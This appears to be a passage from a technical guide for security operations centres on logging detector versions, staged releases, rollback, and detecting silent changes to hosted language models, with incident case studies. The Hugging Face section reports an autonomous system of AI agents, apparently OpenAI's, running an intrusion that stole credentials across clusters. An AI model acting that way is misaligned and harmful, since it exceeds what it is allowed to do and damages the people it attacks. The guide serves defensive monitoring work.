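Some SOCs cannot afford a second detector. There is no publicly reported case of a backdoored detection model in a security product, so relying on a single detector from an accountable vendor can be reasonable if the SOC records the risk and who accepted it. That decision should cover only the version the SOC tested, because an attacker could still plant a backdoor gradually through retraining data.

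## Logging model versions and releasing updates in stages

A SOC that has approved flow-classifier 3.2 also needs to know which version scored each event. An engineer may have put version 3.3 on half the sensors, a machine switched off for a month may come back online running 3.1, and someone may adjust the threshold between shifts. The version record is a log of the exact model, feature code and threshold that produced each verdict.

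### What to write beside each verdict

Here is an entry for the accounts department's night-time transfer, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What the SOC could not establish later without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, sensor and event number | 02:14:07 UTC on 9 June 2026, sensor 12, connection 48211906 | Which connection the verdict concerns, and where to find the original record |
| Digest of the model | SHA-256 digest of the files for version 3.2 | Whether an altered or outdated copy scored the event |
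| Feature code | flow-features 2.7 | Whether scores moved because a unit or field changed |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Whether the approved setting would have raised an alert |
| Rules or prompts | Exclusion list 41 | Whether a rule hid the alert after the model had scored the event |
| Score and verdict | 0.83, alert | How near the event came to the other verdict |

The program that runs the model should compute the digest from the files it loads. If it copies a version number from the deployment system instead, the log shows only what someone meant to install. For a triage language model, the log entry also needs the digest of the prompt template and the generation settings. For a hosted model, the SOC can log only the name and version that the provider reports.

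The SOC should also log events that score below the threshold, because they include missed attacks. The log will be large but manageable. At about 130 bytes an entry, 10 million events a day take up 1.3 GB, or roughly 475 GB a year before compression. Repeats of the same few digests take up most of that space. The SOC can instead store each combination of model, feature code, threshold and rules once, and record its assigned number with each verdict. This reduces an entry to about 35 bytes and the year's total to about 128 GB.

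A smaller log would record only when each machine changed versions. That works for a single server but works badly during a staged release, when two versions run side by side and a sensor may switch an hour late because it was offline.

An analyst who finds a missed attack months later can use the full log to rerun the event through the same files and get the same score, provided the SOC has kept those files and the original connection record. Without the log, she may not be able to tell whether the model missed the attack because of a bad update or because the network had changed.

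### Making the log tamper-evident

An intruder who can edit a threshold file may be able to edit the log as well. They could raise the threshold to 0.90 at 02:00, send out stolen files, restore 0.80 at 04:00 and edit the log entries for those two hours to match. A check of the installed files at 08:00 would find nothing wrong.

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a digest computed from its own contents and the digest of the entry before it:

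$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here r is the entry, H is a digest function such as SHA-256, and the two bars join the data on either side. Changing one old entry changes its digest and every later one. The intruder could recompute the whole chain, so the logging program has to send the latest digest and the number of entries somewhere he can't write, such as write-once storage under a separate account. If it does this every five minutes, he has at most five minutes to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

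The chain protects only what the program has already written. An intruder who controls the program can make it log a threshold of 0.80 while it applies 0.90. To catch that, a separate machine has to rescore a sample of events with the approved files and compare the verdicts.

### Faulty updates in Exchange Online

Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service, and its spam filter is one of the few security tools whose model faults are publicly documented. In April 2025, a machine-learning model in the filter began marking legitimate messages with Adobe links as spam. The fault lasted from 22 to 24 April, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, which quotes Microsoft's explanation that the messages resembled ones used in spam attacks. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam* reports that users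 also received warnings that they had clicked a malicious link.

The false alarms also led users to expose confidential documents. ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files and links, saw a sharp rise in Adobe document links that Microsoft's Defender XDR had wrongly marked as malicious. ANY.RUN said users had uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies, and it made those analyses private to stop the leak.

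A day later, at 09:24 UTC on 25 April, the filter began to flag mail from Gmail, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Microsoft again blamed a machine-learning model and the mail's similarity to spam. On 1 May it announced that it had fixed the problem by returning to the "previous working version" of the model, which BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) also reports. This strongly suggests that a new version had caused the fault, though Microsoft did not publish how it had tested or released that version. Microsoft had been more explicit about a fault in December 2024 that flagged legitimate outgoing mail. In the notice copied in AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024), it blamed "a recent change to our model".

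Customers had no way to restore the old model themselves. Microsoft suggested rules to allow mail from Gmail, which would have kept legitimate messages out of the junk folder but could have let in spam sent from Gmail accounts. A SOC that adds such a rule in a hurry should give it an expiry date.

Customers also couldn't tell which version had classified a given message. In a Microsoft forum thread, *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, an administrator describes a message from Gmail that reached one recipient but was quarantined for another. Two versions of the model running at once could explain this, but so could different settings for the two recipients. A version number beside each verdict would have helped to identify the cause. The published times also disagree. The copy of the notice in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations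 at 2025-05-05 08:04)* (2025) has the Gmail fault starting at 09:00 Japanese time on 26 April, almost 15 hours after Digitpatrox's time. The university's page is probably less reliable, since it lists some faults as starting after their own last update.

In February 2026 Exchange Online quarantined legitimate mail for a week. Microsoft's final notice on the incident, *EX1227432* (2026), gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule about web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated phishing. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) gives the same cause. In its first notices, Microsoft had cited only "ever-evolving criteria", which could equally have meant a model.

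The notices collected in IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) show how slow the recovery was. On 5 February Microsoft put the affected addresses on an allow list and expected new mail to get through. By 7 February it had new reports of quarantined mail. On 9 February it found a problem with unblocking some addresses, which it had to solve before releasing the messages. It released the last of them on 12 February.

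Models and rules can also fail together. On 4 September 2026 an anti-spam model slowed mail from outside senders for about seven hours. According to the notices in IsDown's *Users may experience delays sending and receiving email messages from external domains* (2026), Microsoft switched the model off, then found that a separate rule was still delaying some messages and switched that off too. The notices don't mention an update, so the cause may have been new traffic rather than a change to the model.

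In November 2026 Microsoft's servers rejected legitimate mail to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses after an update to the spam rules. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、Outlook.com宛てメールが届かない不具合を修正 迷惑メール判定の誤りが原因* (2026) reports that users first complained around 6 November and that Microsoft rolled the update back and restored service on 9 November. In February Microsoft could release the affected messages from quarantine, but this time the servers had returned them to the senders. Windows Central's *Missing emails in Outlook?* notes that recipients therefore had no way of finding them.

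Nearly all of these faults blocked or delayed legitimate mail. The Hiroshima page lists one exception, from May 2025, when possible phishing messages went to users' junk folders instead of quarantine, but it gives no cause. Missed phishing draws few complaints, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often updates lower recall.

### CrowdStrike's two update channels

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines running Falcon, the company's endpoint sensor. The machine-learning models in the sensor were not involved. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that updates reached customers by two routes, which had very different safeguards at the time.

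| | Sensor releases | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What travels this way | Program code, machine-learning models and templates for detection rules | Patterns of behaviour to look for, as configuration data |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests, then CrowdStrike's own machines, then early adopters | An automatic validator, plus a stress test when a template was new |
| Staged release | Yes | No |
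| Customer's choice | The newest version, or one or two versions older | CrowdStrike promised more control after the failure |

The faulty file was Rapid Response Content. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that defined 21 inputs, while the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months, because the tests and the first files to use the template accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value for that input. The validator approved the pattern because it was built to check against 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read the missing input, which crashed Windows.

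CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected machines that came online afterwards but did not repair those that had already crashed. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

A customer who had chosen to stay one or two sensor versions behind would still have received the faulty file if the sensor was version 7.11 or later. The delay applied only to sensor releases, which were already staged. Staying behind also meant running older machine-learning models, because those ship with the sensor. A SOC therefore has to ask its vendor what each update route carries, who gets updates first on each route, and whether the customer can hold them back. The version record needs both the sensor version and the content version, because the two change independently.

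A detection model can have the same kind of mismatch without crashing. If the feature code stops supplying one of the model's inputs, some software reports an error, but other software fills in a zero or treats the value as missing, and the model keeps returning scores. In CrowdStrike's tests, the 21st field never affected the result. Release tests should therefore check that every input arrives and takes more than one value.

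### A release in stages

Since the failure, CrowdStrike has released Rapid Response Content in stages as well. An update goes first to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to successively larger groups. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data before expanding the release or withdrawing the update. Customers can choose when and where to install it.

A SOC that maintains its own detector can do much the same. Suppose it wants to replace flow-classifier 3.2 with 3.3.

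| Stage | What the SOC does | Faults it is good at finding | Faults it may not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs both versions on a stored week of traffic and on test attacks | Newly missed attacks; a jump in alerts from one office or service | Slow scoring under load; problems with traffic newer than the recording |
| Silent running | Runs both versions on live events, but only 3.2 raises alerts | Missing inputs, errors under load, unexpected disagreements | Attacks that both versions miss |
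| Small share of machines | Lets 3.3 raise alerts on 1% of machines | Crashes, false alarms, legitimate work blocked | A moderate fall in recall |
| Full release | Extends 3.3 to 10%, then 50%, then all machines | Problems on unusual machines | Gradual decay later on |

The replay has to start from the original connection records. If the SOC has stored only the rows of numbers that the old feature code produced, the replay will test the new weights but not the new feature code, and the change from bytes to kilobytes would go undetected.

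In silent running, the two versions score the same events, so differences in traffic can't explain differences in alerts. Two versions that each have a false-positive rate of 0.1% could disagree on up to 20,000 harmless events a day, if they never raise the same false alarm. Analysts can group these events by shared values, as they would when comparing independent detectors. Silent running takes more computing power because every event needs two scores. If laptops have little to spare, the SOC could send the inputs to a server and run the new version there.

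The third stage is the first in which a bad version can do harm, and it is much better at revealing false alarms than missed attacks. With traffic and attacks spread evenly across the example network, 1% of the machines would produce about 100 false alerts and face one attack a day. If version 3.3 doubled the false alerts to 200, the SOC would know by the evening. If it cut recall from 95% to 70%, it would miss one extra attack every four days, which nobody would be likely to notice. The SOC should therefore run seeded test attacks on these machines. With 200 test attacks, it would expect about 190 detections at 95% recall and 140 at 70%.

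The first group to receive an update should include each type of machine and each office. IT departments often try updates on their own computers first, but an administrator's traffic is very different from an accountant's.

The waiting time between stages depends on the type of fault. CrowdStrike's file crashed a machine the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, so even a short trial on a few machines would probably have exposed it. False alarms vary over the working week, and some appear only when the payroll runs at the end of the month. The replay and the seeded attacks matter because even a long wait won't reliably expose missed attacks.

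### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version known to work. The SOC should set the conditions for it before the release, because people may defend the new version once it is in use. For example, the SOC might return to version 3.2 if the new version crashes even once, if false alerts rise by half, or if recall on any type of test attack falls by more than five percentage points. Someone on each shift needs the authority to roll back without calling a meeting.

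A rollback has to restore the whole artefact, including both the weights and the threshold. Version 3.3 may give scores on a different scale, so its team may have moved the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65. If an engineer restores only the old weights, the old model will run with the new threshold, which nobody has tested and which could flood the queue with alerts. Restoring only the old threshold may cause recall to collapse. The SOC should practise a rollback on a few machines before it needs one, because old weights sometimes won't load with a newer library.

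Rolling back to 3.2 changes only future verdicts. The SOC still has to rescore every event that 3.3 handled, in case it let an attack through, and release anything it wrongly blocked. The version record lists exactly which events 3.3 handled. If a tool supports both options, quarantining messages is safer than rejecting them during the first days of a release, because a quarantined message can still reach its recipient after the rollback, as the November fault at Microsoft illustrates.

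### Equal recall with different misses

Two versions can have the same recall and miss different attacks. Suppose 3.2 and 3.3 each miss 50 of 1,000 test attacks.

| | 3.3 catches | 3.3 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 catches | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| 3.2 misses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Both versions have 95% recall, so a release test that compares only recall would show no change. Yet 3.3 misses 40 attacks that 3.2 caught, 4% of the whole set. Machine-learning researchers call these negative flips. They are a particular problem in security because a SOC may have relied on those detections when it decided it didn't need another tool, and because an attacker's old malware that had stopped working may work again.

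Some flips happen by chance. If the team retrained 3.2 on the same data with different random starting numbers, the result would also disagree with the original on some attacks, mostly those with scores close to the threshold. The SOC can use these flips as a baseline. If retraining alone produces 30 flips in each direction, 40 from an update is unremarkable. A drop in an attack's score from 0.81 to 0.79 is also less worrying than a drop from 0.97 to 0.05, which suggests that the new version no longer detects something the old one did.

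The 40 newly missed attacks matter most if they have something in common. If 30 of them use the same method of remote control, and the test set contains 60 attacks of that kind, then version 3.3 misses at least half of that kind even though its overall recall stayed level. The SOC should list the newly missed attacks by type before looking at the total. It makes sense to keep a short list of attacks that no new version may miss, starting with those that have already succeeded against the organisation.

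Rejecting every version with a negative flip would be a mistake, because 3.3 also catches 40 attacks that 3.2 missed, and these may be the more recent ones. There are several ways to keep most of both:

- Run both versions and raise an alert when either flags an event. This would catch 990 of the 1,000 attacks, but it could double the false alerts.
- Write signatures for the newly missed attacks, if they are specific enough.
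- Retrain 3.3 with an extra penalty for getting wrong what 3.2 got right. This usually reduces the flips, but it ties the new model to the old one's judgement and may cost it some of its gains.

The SOC can't retrain a commercial product, but its seeded test attacks will at least show which detections an update has lost.

### The cost of waiting

A staged release keeps most machines on the old version for longer, so some attacks will succeed that the new version would have caught. PyPI's advice to wait a few days before installing a new package suits libraries better than detectors, because a detector update that covers a new attack loses value during the wait, while a library rarely does.

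A rough calculation can help to decide how long to wait. Let g be the extra attacks per day that a good new version would catch, d the delay in days, and p the chance that an update is seriously faulty. A faulty version misses m extra attacks a day for n days before anyone notices, and the staged release has a chance c of catching the fault first. The delay is worthwhile if

$$p\,c\,m\,n > (1-p)\,g\,d$$

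On the example network, a good update that raises recall from 90% to 95% catches 5 more attacks a day, while a bad one that lowers recall by 25 points misses 25 more a day, perhaps for 30 days. If the stages catch 80% of such faults, a seven-day delay prevents as many missed attacks as it causes when about 1 update in 18 is seriously faulty. For a two-day delay, the figure is about 1 in 60. These estimates count only missed attacks. Including crashes and blocked mail would strengthen the case for waiting longer, and staging catches those faults best.

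Few SOCs know how often their updates are faulty, but they can use the formula to see which quantities matter. For a routine update with a small improvement, several days of testing do little harm. During a fast-moving attack that the old version mostly misses, g might be 50, and a seven-day delay would make sense only if more than a third of updates were faulty. Even then, some delay is usually worthwhile. An hour of replay and a trial on a few machines would break even at about 1 faulty update in 145, even if it caught only 40% of the faults.

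Responding to an urgent attack may also not require a new model. A narrow rule is quicker to write and test, and easier to withdraw, than a retrained model that may change thousands of other verdicts. Small, urgent changes still need a trial, since CrowdStrike's fast channel existed for this purpose and Microsoft's February rule was also meant to keep up with new phishing. If the rule only raises alerts at first, a mistake will waste analysts' time but won't stop anyone's work.

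## Keeping track of hosted models that change without notice

A SOC that sends its alerts to a hosted language model can't compute a digest of the weights, because the files never leave the provider's machines. Even if the provider published a signed digest, the SOC couldn't tell whether the signed file had produced a particular answer. A lot can change while the model name in the SOC's logs stays the same.

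| What can change | Possible effect on a triage tool |
|---|---|
| Weights | Further training alters which alerts the model ranks as serious |
| Compression | The provider switches to a quantised copy to save money, and some borderline verdicts flip |
| System prompt (the provider's own instructions, placed before the user's text) | The model becomes more cautious, or answers in a format that the tool can't read |
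| Safety filters | The service starts to refuse alerts that contain attack commands |
| Routing | Some requests reach a badly configured server or a cheaper model |
| Hardware and serving software | Rounding differences or bugs change the words that the model picks |
| Retirement | The model disappears, or its name leads to a different model |

Attackers and insiders can also make such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

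### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The filters of hosted models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its systems, which it disclosed on 16 July 2026. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one in a loader that could run code supplied with the data and one in the handling of a configuration template. The attacker took over the machine that was processing the dataset, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents ran the whole campaign, carrying out many thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

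Hugging Face's triage model flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals in the company's security data. Responders first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on the company's own machines. It reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

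The attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and checked that its container images and published packages were clean. It published these findings within days of detecting the attack, while it was still assessing whether the attacker had reached customers' data. A SOC that had recorded the digests of its downloaded models before July could check those models for itself.

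Hugging Face blames the delay on the filters, which could not distinguish a responder from an attacker, while the attacker was bound by no usage policy. But some providers offer vetted security teams access with looser filters, and Hugging Face doesn't mention having arranged any, so the delay may have been partly a failure of preparation. This is uncertain because the disclosure names neither the providers nor the kind of account the team used. Either way, a SOC should apply for such access before an incident and test it on logs from an old one. Looser filters would still not have solved the confidentiality problem, since the log referred to credentials that Hugging Face did not want to send outside the company.

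Hugging Face's responders noticed the refusals because they were waiting for the results, but in automated triage there may be nobody waiting. If the tool searches each answer for the word "critical", it may file an alert as low priority when the model has refused to answer. The tool should send every alert without a valid verdict to an analyst. The SOC should also count refusals each day, because a sudden rise may be the first sign that a filter has changed.

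### Evidence that hosted models change

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the original test of whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost ability in these results. They argued in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the test contained only primes, such a change in the default guess would look like a lost skill.

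Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which called almost every number composite. Guessing would score about 50%, so the March version seems to have been doing more than guessing, but it scored only 59.6% without an instruction to reason step by step. The June version did not follow that instruction, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. The June version might still have managed the task with a different prompt.

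This criticism matters less for a triage tool, which sends the same prompt every time. If the model stops following that prompt, the tool stops working properly, even if the model could do better with a different prompt. The study's more important limit for a SOC is that OpenAI offered the two versions separately, so the study measured the effect of moving from one version to another and is not evidence that either version changed.

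Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
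| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | From late August; fixes on 4 and 12 September | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

The version names did not reflect any of this. Some customers were affected much more than others, because once a request reached a wrong server, the same customer's next requests were likely to go there too. A SOC could have received bad answers all afternoon while another customer saw nothing unusual. On Amazon's service, misrouting of the same model peaked at only 0.18% of requests.

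Anthropic tests changes and releases them to small groups first, but its evaluations missed the faults because the results were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and users' complaints conflicted because each fault had different symptoms. Anthropic announced on its status page on 12 September that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025), more than five weeks after the misrouting began.

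Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each is one provider's version of one model) every hour for over four months. They detected 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. None were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models with public weights, which many companies host. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without the providers' records, outsiders can't tell how many of the suspected changes were new models and how many were minor changes to software or hardware.

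Together AI's public changelog confirms that in January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have missed the switch. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected it from the model's answers alone.

### A daily set of security prompts

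The simplest test is to send the model the same set of past alerts every day and count the verdicts that change. A SOC might choose 200 alerts, half of them real attacks, and remove any names and passwords. It should run the set repeatedly in the first week to learn how many verdicts change by chance. If the usual number is between 2 and 6, a day with 15 changes is worth investigating.

The set should include attack commands, so that it also reveals stricter filters. The SOC should record the number of refusals, the number of answers its software can't read, and the average answer length. The drop in the length of GPT-4's answers would have been noticeable on the first day, even to someone who couldn't check whether its answers about prime numbers were correct.

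The daily run costs about 84 cents, or roughly $300 a year, assuming each alert takes 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), each answer takes 100, and prices are $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

But a daily set of prompts can easily miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, one or two prompts in a set of 200 would have gone to the wrong servers on an average day, and none on about one day in five. At a misrouting rate of 16%, about 32 would have, enough to notice if the wrong servers often gave different verdicts. Spreading the prompts over the day gives a more representative sample than sending them together, because routing and load vary.

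A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send them to the advertised model while sending everything else to a cheaper one, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes. Test prompts would be easy to recognise if they came from a public benchmark, but much harder if they were a SOC's private alerts, especially if mixed with ordinary ones. Asking a model for its name is no substitute for testing it, because Cai and colleagues made several models misidentify themselves by telling them in the system prompt that they were Meta's Llama.

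### Comparing outputs statistically

A model can change without altering any of the 200 verdicts. Statistical tests look for smaller differences by comparing many answers from two periods, or from a hosted model and a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt when the model is in a known state, and call these set A.
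2. Collect the same number later, and call these set B.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity.
4. Compare the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets.

Writing s for average similarity, the difference between the sets is

$$D = s_{AA} + s_{BB} - 2s_{AB}$$

If the model has not changed, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the test shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time. If only 1% of shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

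In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as compression and watermarking, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. At the 1% false-alarm rate used for these audits, fewer than one false alarm would be expected across all 31 endpoints. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider knew of the results before publication.

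A large D doesn't mean the model has become worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between D and differences in accuracy on a coding test. A SOC that finds a change should therefore run its security prompts before deciding what to do.

Some services also return log probabilities, which measure how probable each possible next token was under the model. These give much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues sent a single letter, "x", asked for one token back and compared the average log probabilities over time. They tested this method on five small models with deliberate changes, some as slight as one step of further training. The table gives each test's AUC for telling changed models from unchanged ones. The costs are for hourly sampling at the prices they used for GPT-4.1.

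| Method | Prompts | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 1 letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 text passages | 0.670 | $146 |
| Multiple-choice benchmark | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues works without them. It uses prompts for which the model finds two first words equally likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of word is. If one word's internal score is higher than the other's by δ, then at temperature T the odds in its favour are

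$$e^{\delta/T}$$

When the two words' scores are tied (δ = 0), each word appears about half the time. If a small update then puts one word ahead by 0.01, at a temperature of 0.001 the odds in its favor become about 22,000 to 1, and the other word almost never appears. The researchers looked for suitable prompts by sending short random ones three times each and keeping those that got different answers. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints.

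Each check sends five of these prompts three times each. A prompt evenly split between two words gives the same word all three times a quarter of the time, so one such result is weak evidence, but all five prompts would do this in only about one check in 1,000. With hourly checks, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the best rival that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. Daily checks of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch. The method fails when a service hides the start of the model's output, as some do with models that reason before they answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses services that show only a summary of that reasoning.

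Frequent testing brings back the base-rate problem. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, while the model might change perhaps once. If the SOC repeats the test after each alarm and acts only when the second run also raises one, false alarms should fall to about one a year, as long as the two runs are independent.

### Mixed models and honest differences

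These tests are much weaker if the provider uses a different model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy. When 20% came from the copy, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected fewer than 20% of cases even when every answer came from a compressed copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that a low rate of substitution suits a dishonest provider because it saves money while leaving most answers unchanged.

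An honest provider's model can also fail a comparison with a trusted copy, because providers choose their own temperature, system prompt and serving software, often without documenting them. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 78% of cases in which a different model was served and only 8% of those in which the temperature changed slightly. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was set to reason more or less. A SOC would probably want to know about that change too, although it isn't evidence of fraud.

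The SOC can compare a hosted model with a trusted copy only if the model's weights are public. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such method, which compares each hosted answer with typically 100 answers from a local copy. Lineage tests that examine weights can't be used on a hosted model. For a proprietary model, the SOC can compare today's answers with earlier ones, but it can't establish that the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

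Customers could check a hosted model's digest if the provider ran the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can produce signed evidence of which software and weights it has loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues on one graphics processor, this reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. The customer would still have to trust the hardware's maker and know which digest to expect.

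### What a pinned version promises

Many providers offer a general model name, which they switch to a newer model from time to time, and a dated name, which stays with one version. Using the dated name is called pinning. A triage tool should always use the dated name, because otherwise the provider decides when the SOC changes models.

Pinning seems to work well with some providers. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, but they detected one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service over the same period, so a SOC should test the service it uses. A dated name normally refers to the weights, and the provider may still change the filters, hardware or routing, as the faults at Anthropic illustrate.

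A provider's promise to keep a model version unchanged ends when it retires that version. If requests then fail, the SOC at least knows it has a problem. Redirecting requests to another model is more dangerous because the tool keeps running on a model that nobody has approved. A contract should therefore require the provider to give notice of retirement and to return an error instead of substituting another model.

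The SOC should put each retirement date in its calendar and start testing the replacement well before then, through the same staged release as any other update. A side-by-side comparison needs both models to be available, and the SOC can't roll back once the old one is gone. Analysts also can't rerun an old alert on a retired model to find out why it dismissed the alert, so the SOC should keep the full prompt and answer for each verdict, with the same protection as its other sensitive logs.

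### Hosted or self-run

| | Hosted model | Model the SOC runs itself |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The provider decides when the model, its filters and its software change | The SOC can verify the files, choose when to update and roll back |
| Capability | The strongest models, without buying hardware | Models with public weights that fit on the SOC's machines, often in compressed form |
| Confidentiality | Alerts go to an outside company, with any passwords they contain | Alerts can stay on the SOC's own network |
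| Upkeep | The SOC tests for changes and prepares for retirements | The SOC also needs hardware, security patches and people who can run the system |

A SOC that rents a model with public weights from a hosting company has less control than it may expect, since nearly all the changes that Chauvin and colleagues found affected such models. Public weights do make it easier for the SOC to switch hosts or run the model in-house.

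The model that scores highest on general tests may not be the most useful one for security work if its filters reject the evidence. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face to reconstruct a large attack, although Hugging Face did not publish how accurate the analysis was. Hugging Face also has many people who know how to run models. A SOC with three analysts and no suitable hardware might run its own model badly, and faults like Anthropic's could go unnoticed there for longer because fewer users would report them.

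For most small teams, a pinned hosted model is a sensible choice for everyday triage if their contracts allow them to share the data. They should also have a self-run model ready for emergencies, as Hugging Face recommends. This means verifying and testing the model in advance, reserving a machine that can run it and practising with the logs of a past incident. The machine should work without an internet connection, because responders may have to disconnect the network during an attack.

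## Measuring how detectors lose accuracy over time

Flow-classifier 3.2 can pass every file check and still catch fewer attacks each month, because the attacks and the network no longer resemble its training data. To measure how fast its accuracy falls, a SOC needs accuracy figures for events later than the training data. Many published figures are unsuitable because they come from tests that mix past and future events.

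### Why an unchanged detector decays

The simplest cause of lost accuracy is new families of attack, which may have little in common with the examples a classifier was trained on. Attackers also deliberately change their tools. *LAMDA* (2025), which presents a large collection of Android malware, gives the example of SoumniBot, a trojan that evades analysis and detection by disguising its manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its parts and permissions.

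Harmless activity changes as well. If the company buys a backup service that sends 40 megabytes abroad every night, the classifier may raise an alert for every workstation that uses it. Moving file servers to the cloud changes the duration and size of thousands of ordinary connections. These changes mainly cause false alarms at first, but if the SOC raises the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, recall also falls.

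*Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Zhang, 2024) illustrates two ways malware can come to differ from what a model learned. A ransomware detector might, for example, measure how often a program writes to disk and how complex its code is. Newer ransomware might write less often, which changes the value of an existing feature, or use a new encryption library, which the model has no feature for. In tests on Windows and Android malware, changes in existing features harmed detection far more than the lack of new ones. A team with limited time may therefore gain more from collecting recent examples than from designing new features.

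Detectors don't always lose accuracy gradually. In *Behavioral instability in anomaly-based intrusion detection systems under concept drift*, Rasheed and Alobaedy (2026) tested anomaly detectors on three datasets. Some almost stopped detecting attacks, some became oversensitive and others stayed fairly stable. On one industrial dataset, an isolation forest had recall close to zero, while two other methods detected attacks almost perfectly in the periods that contained them. A single score for the whole test can hide such differences.

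### Training on the past and testing on the future

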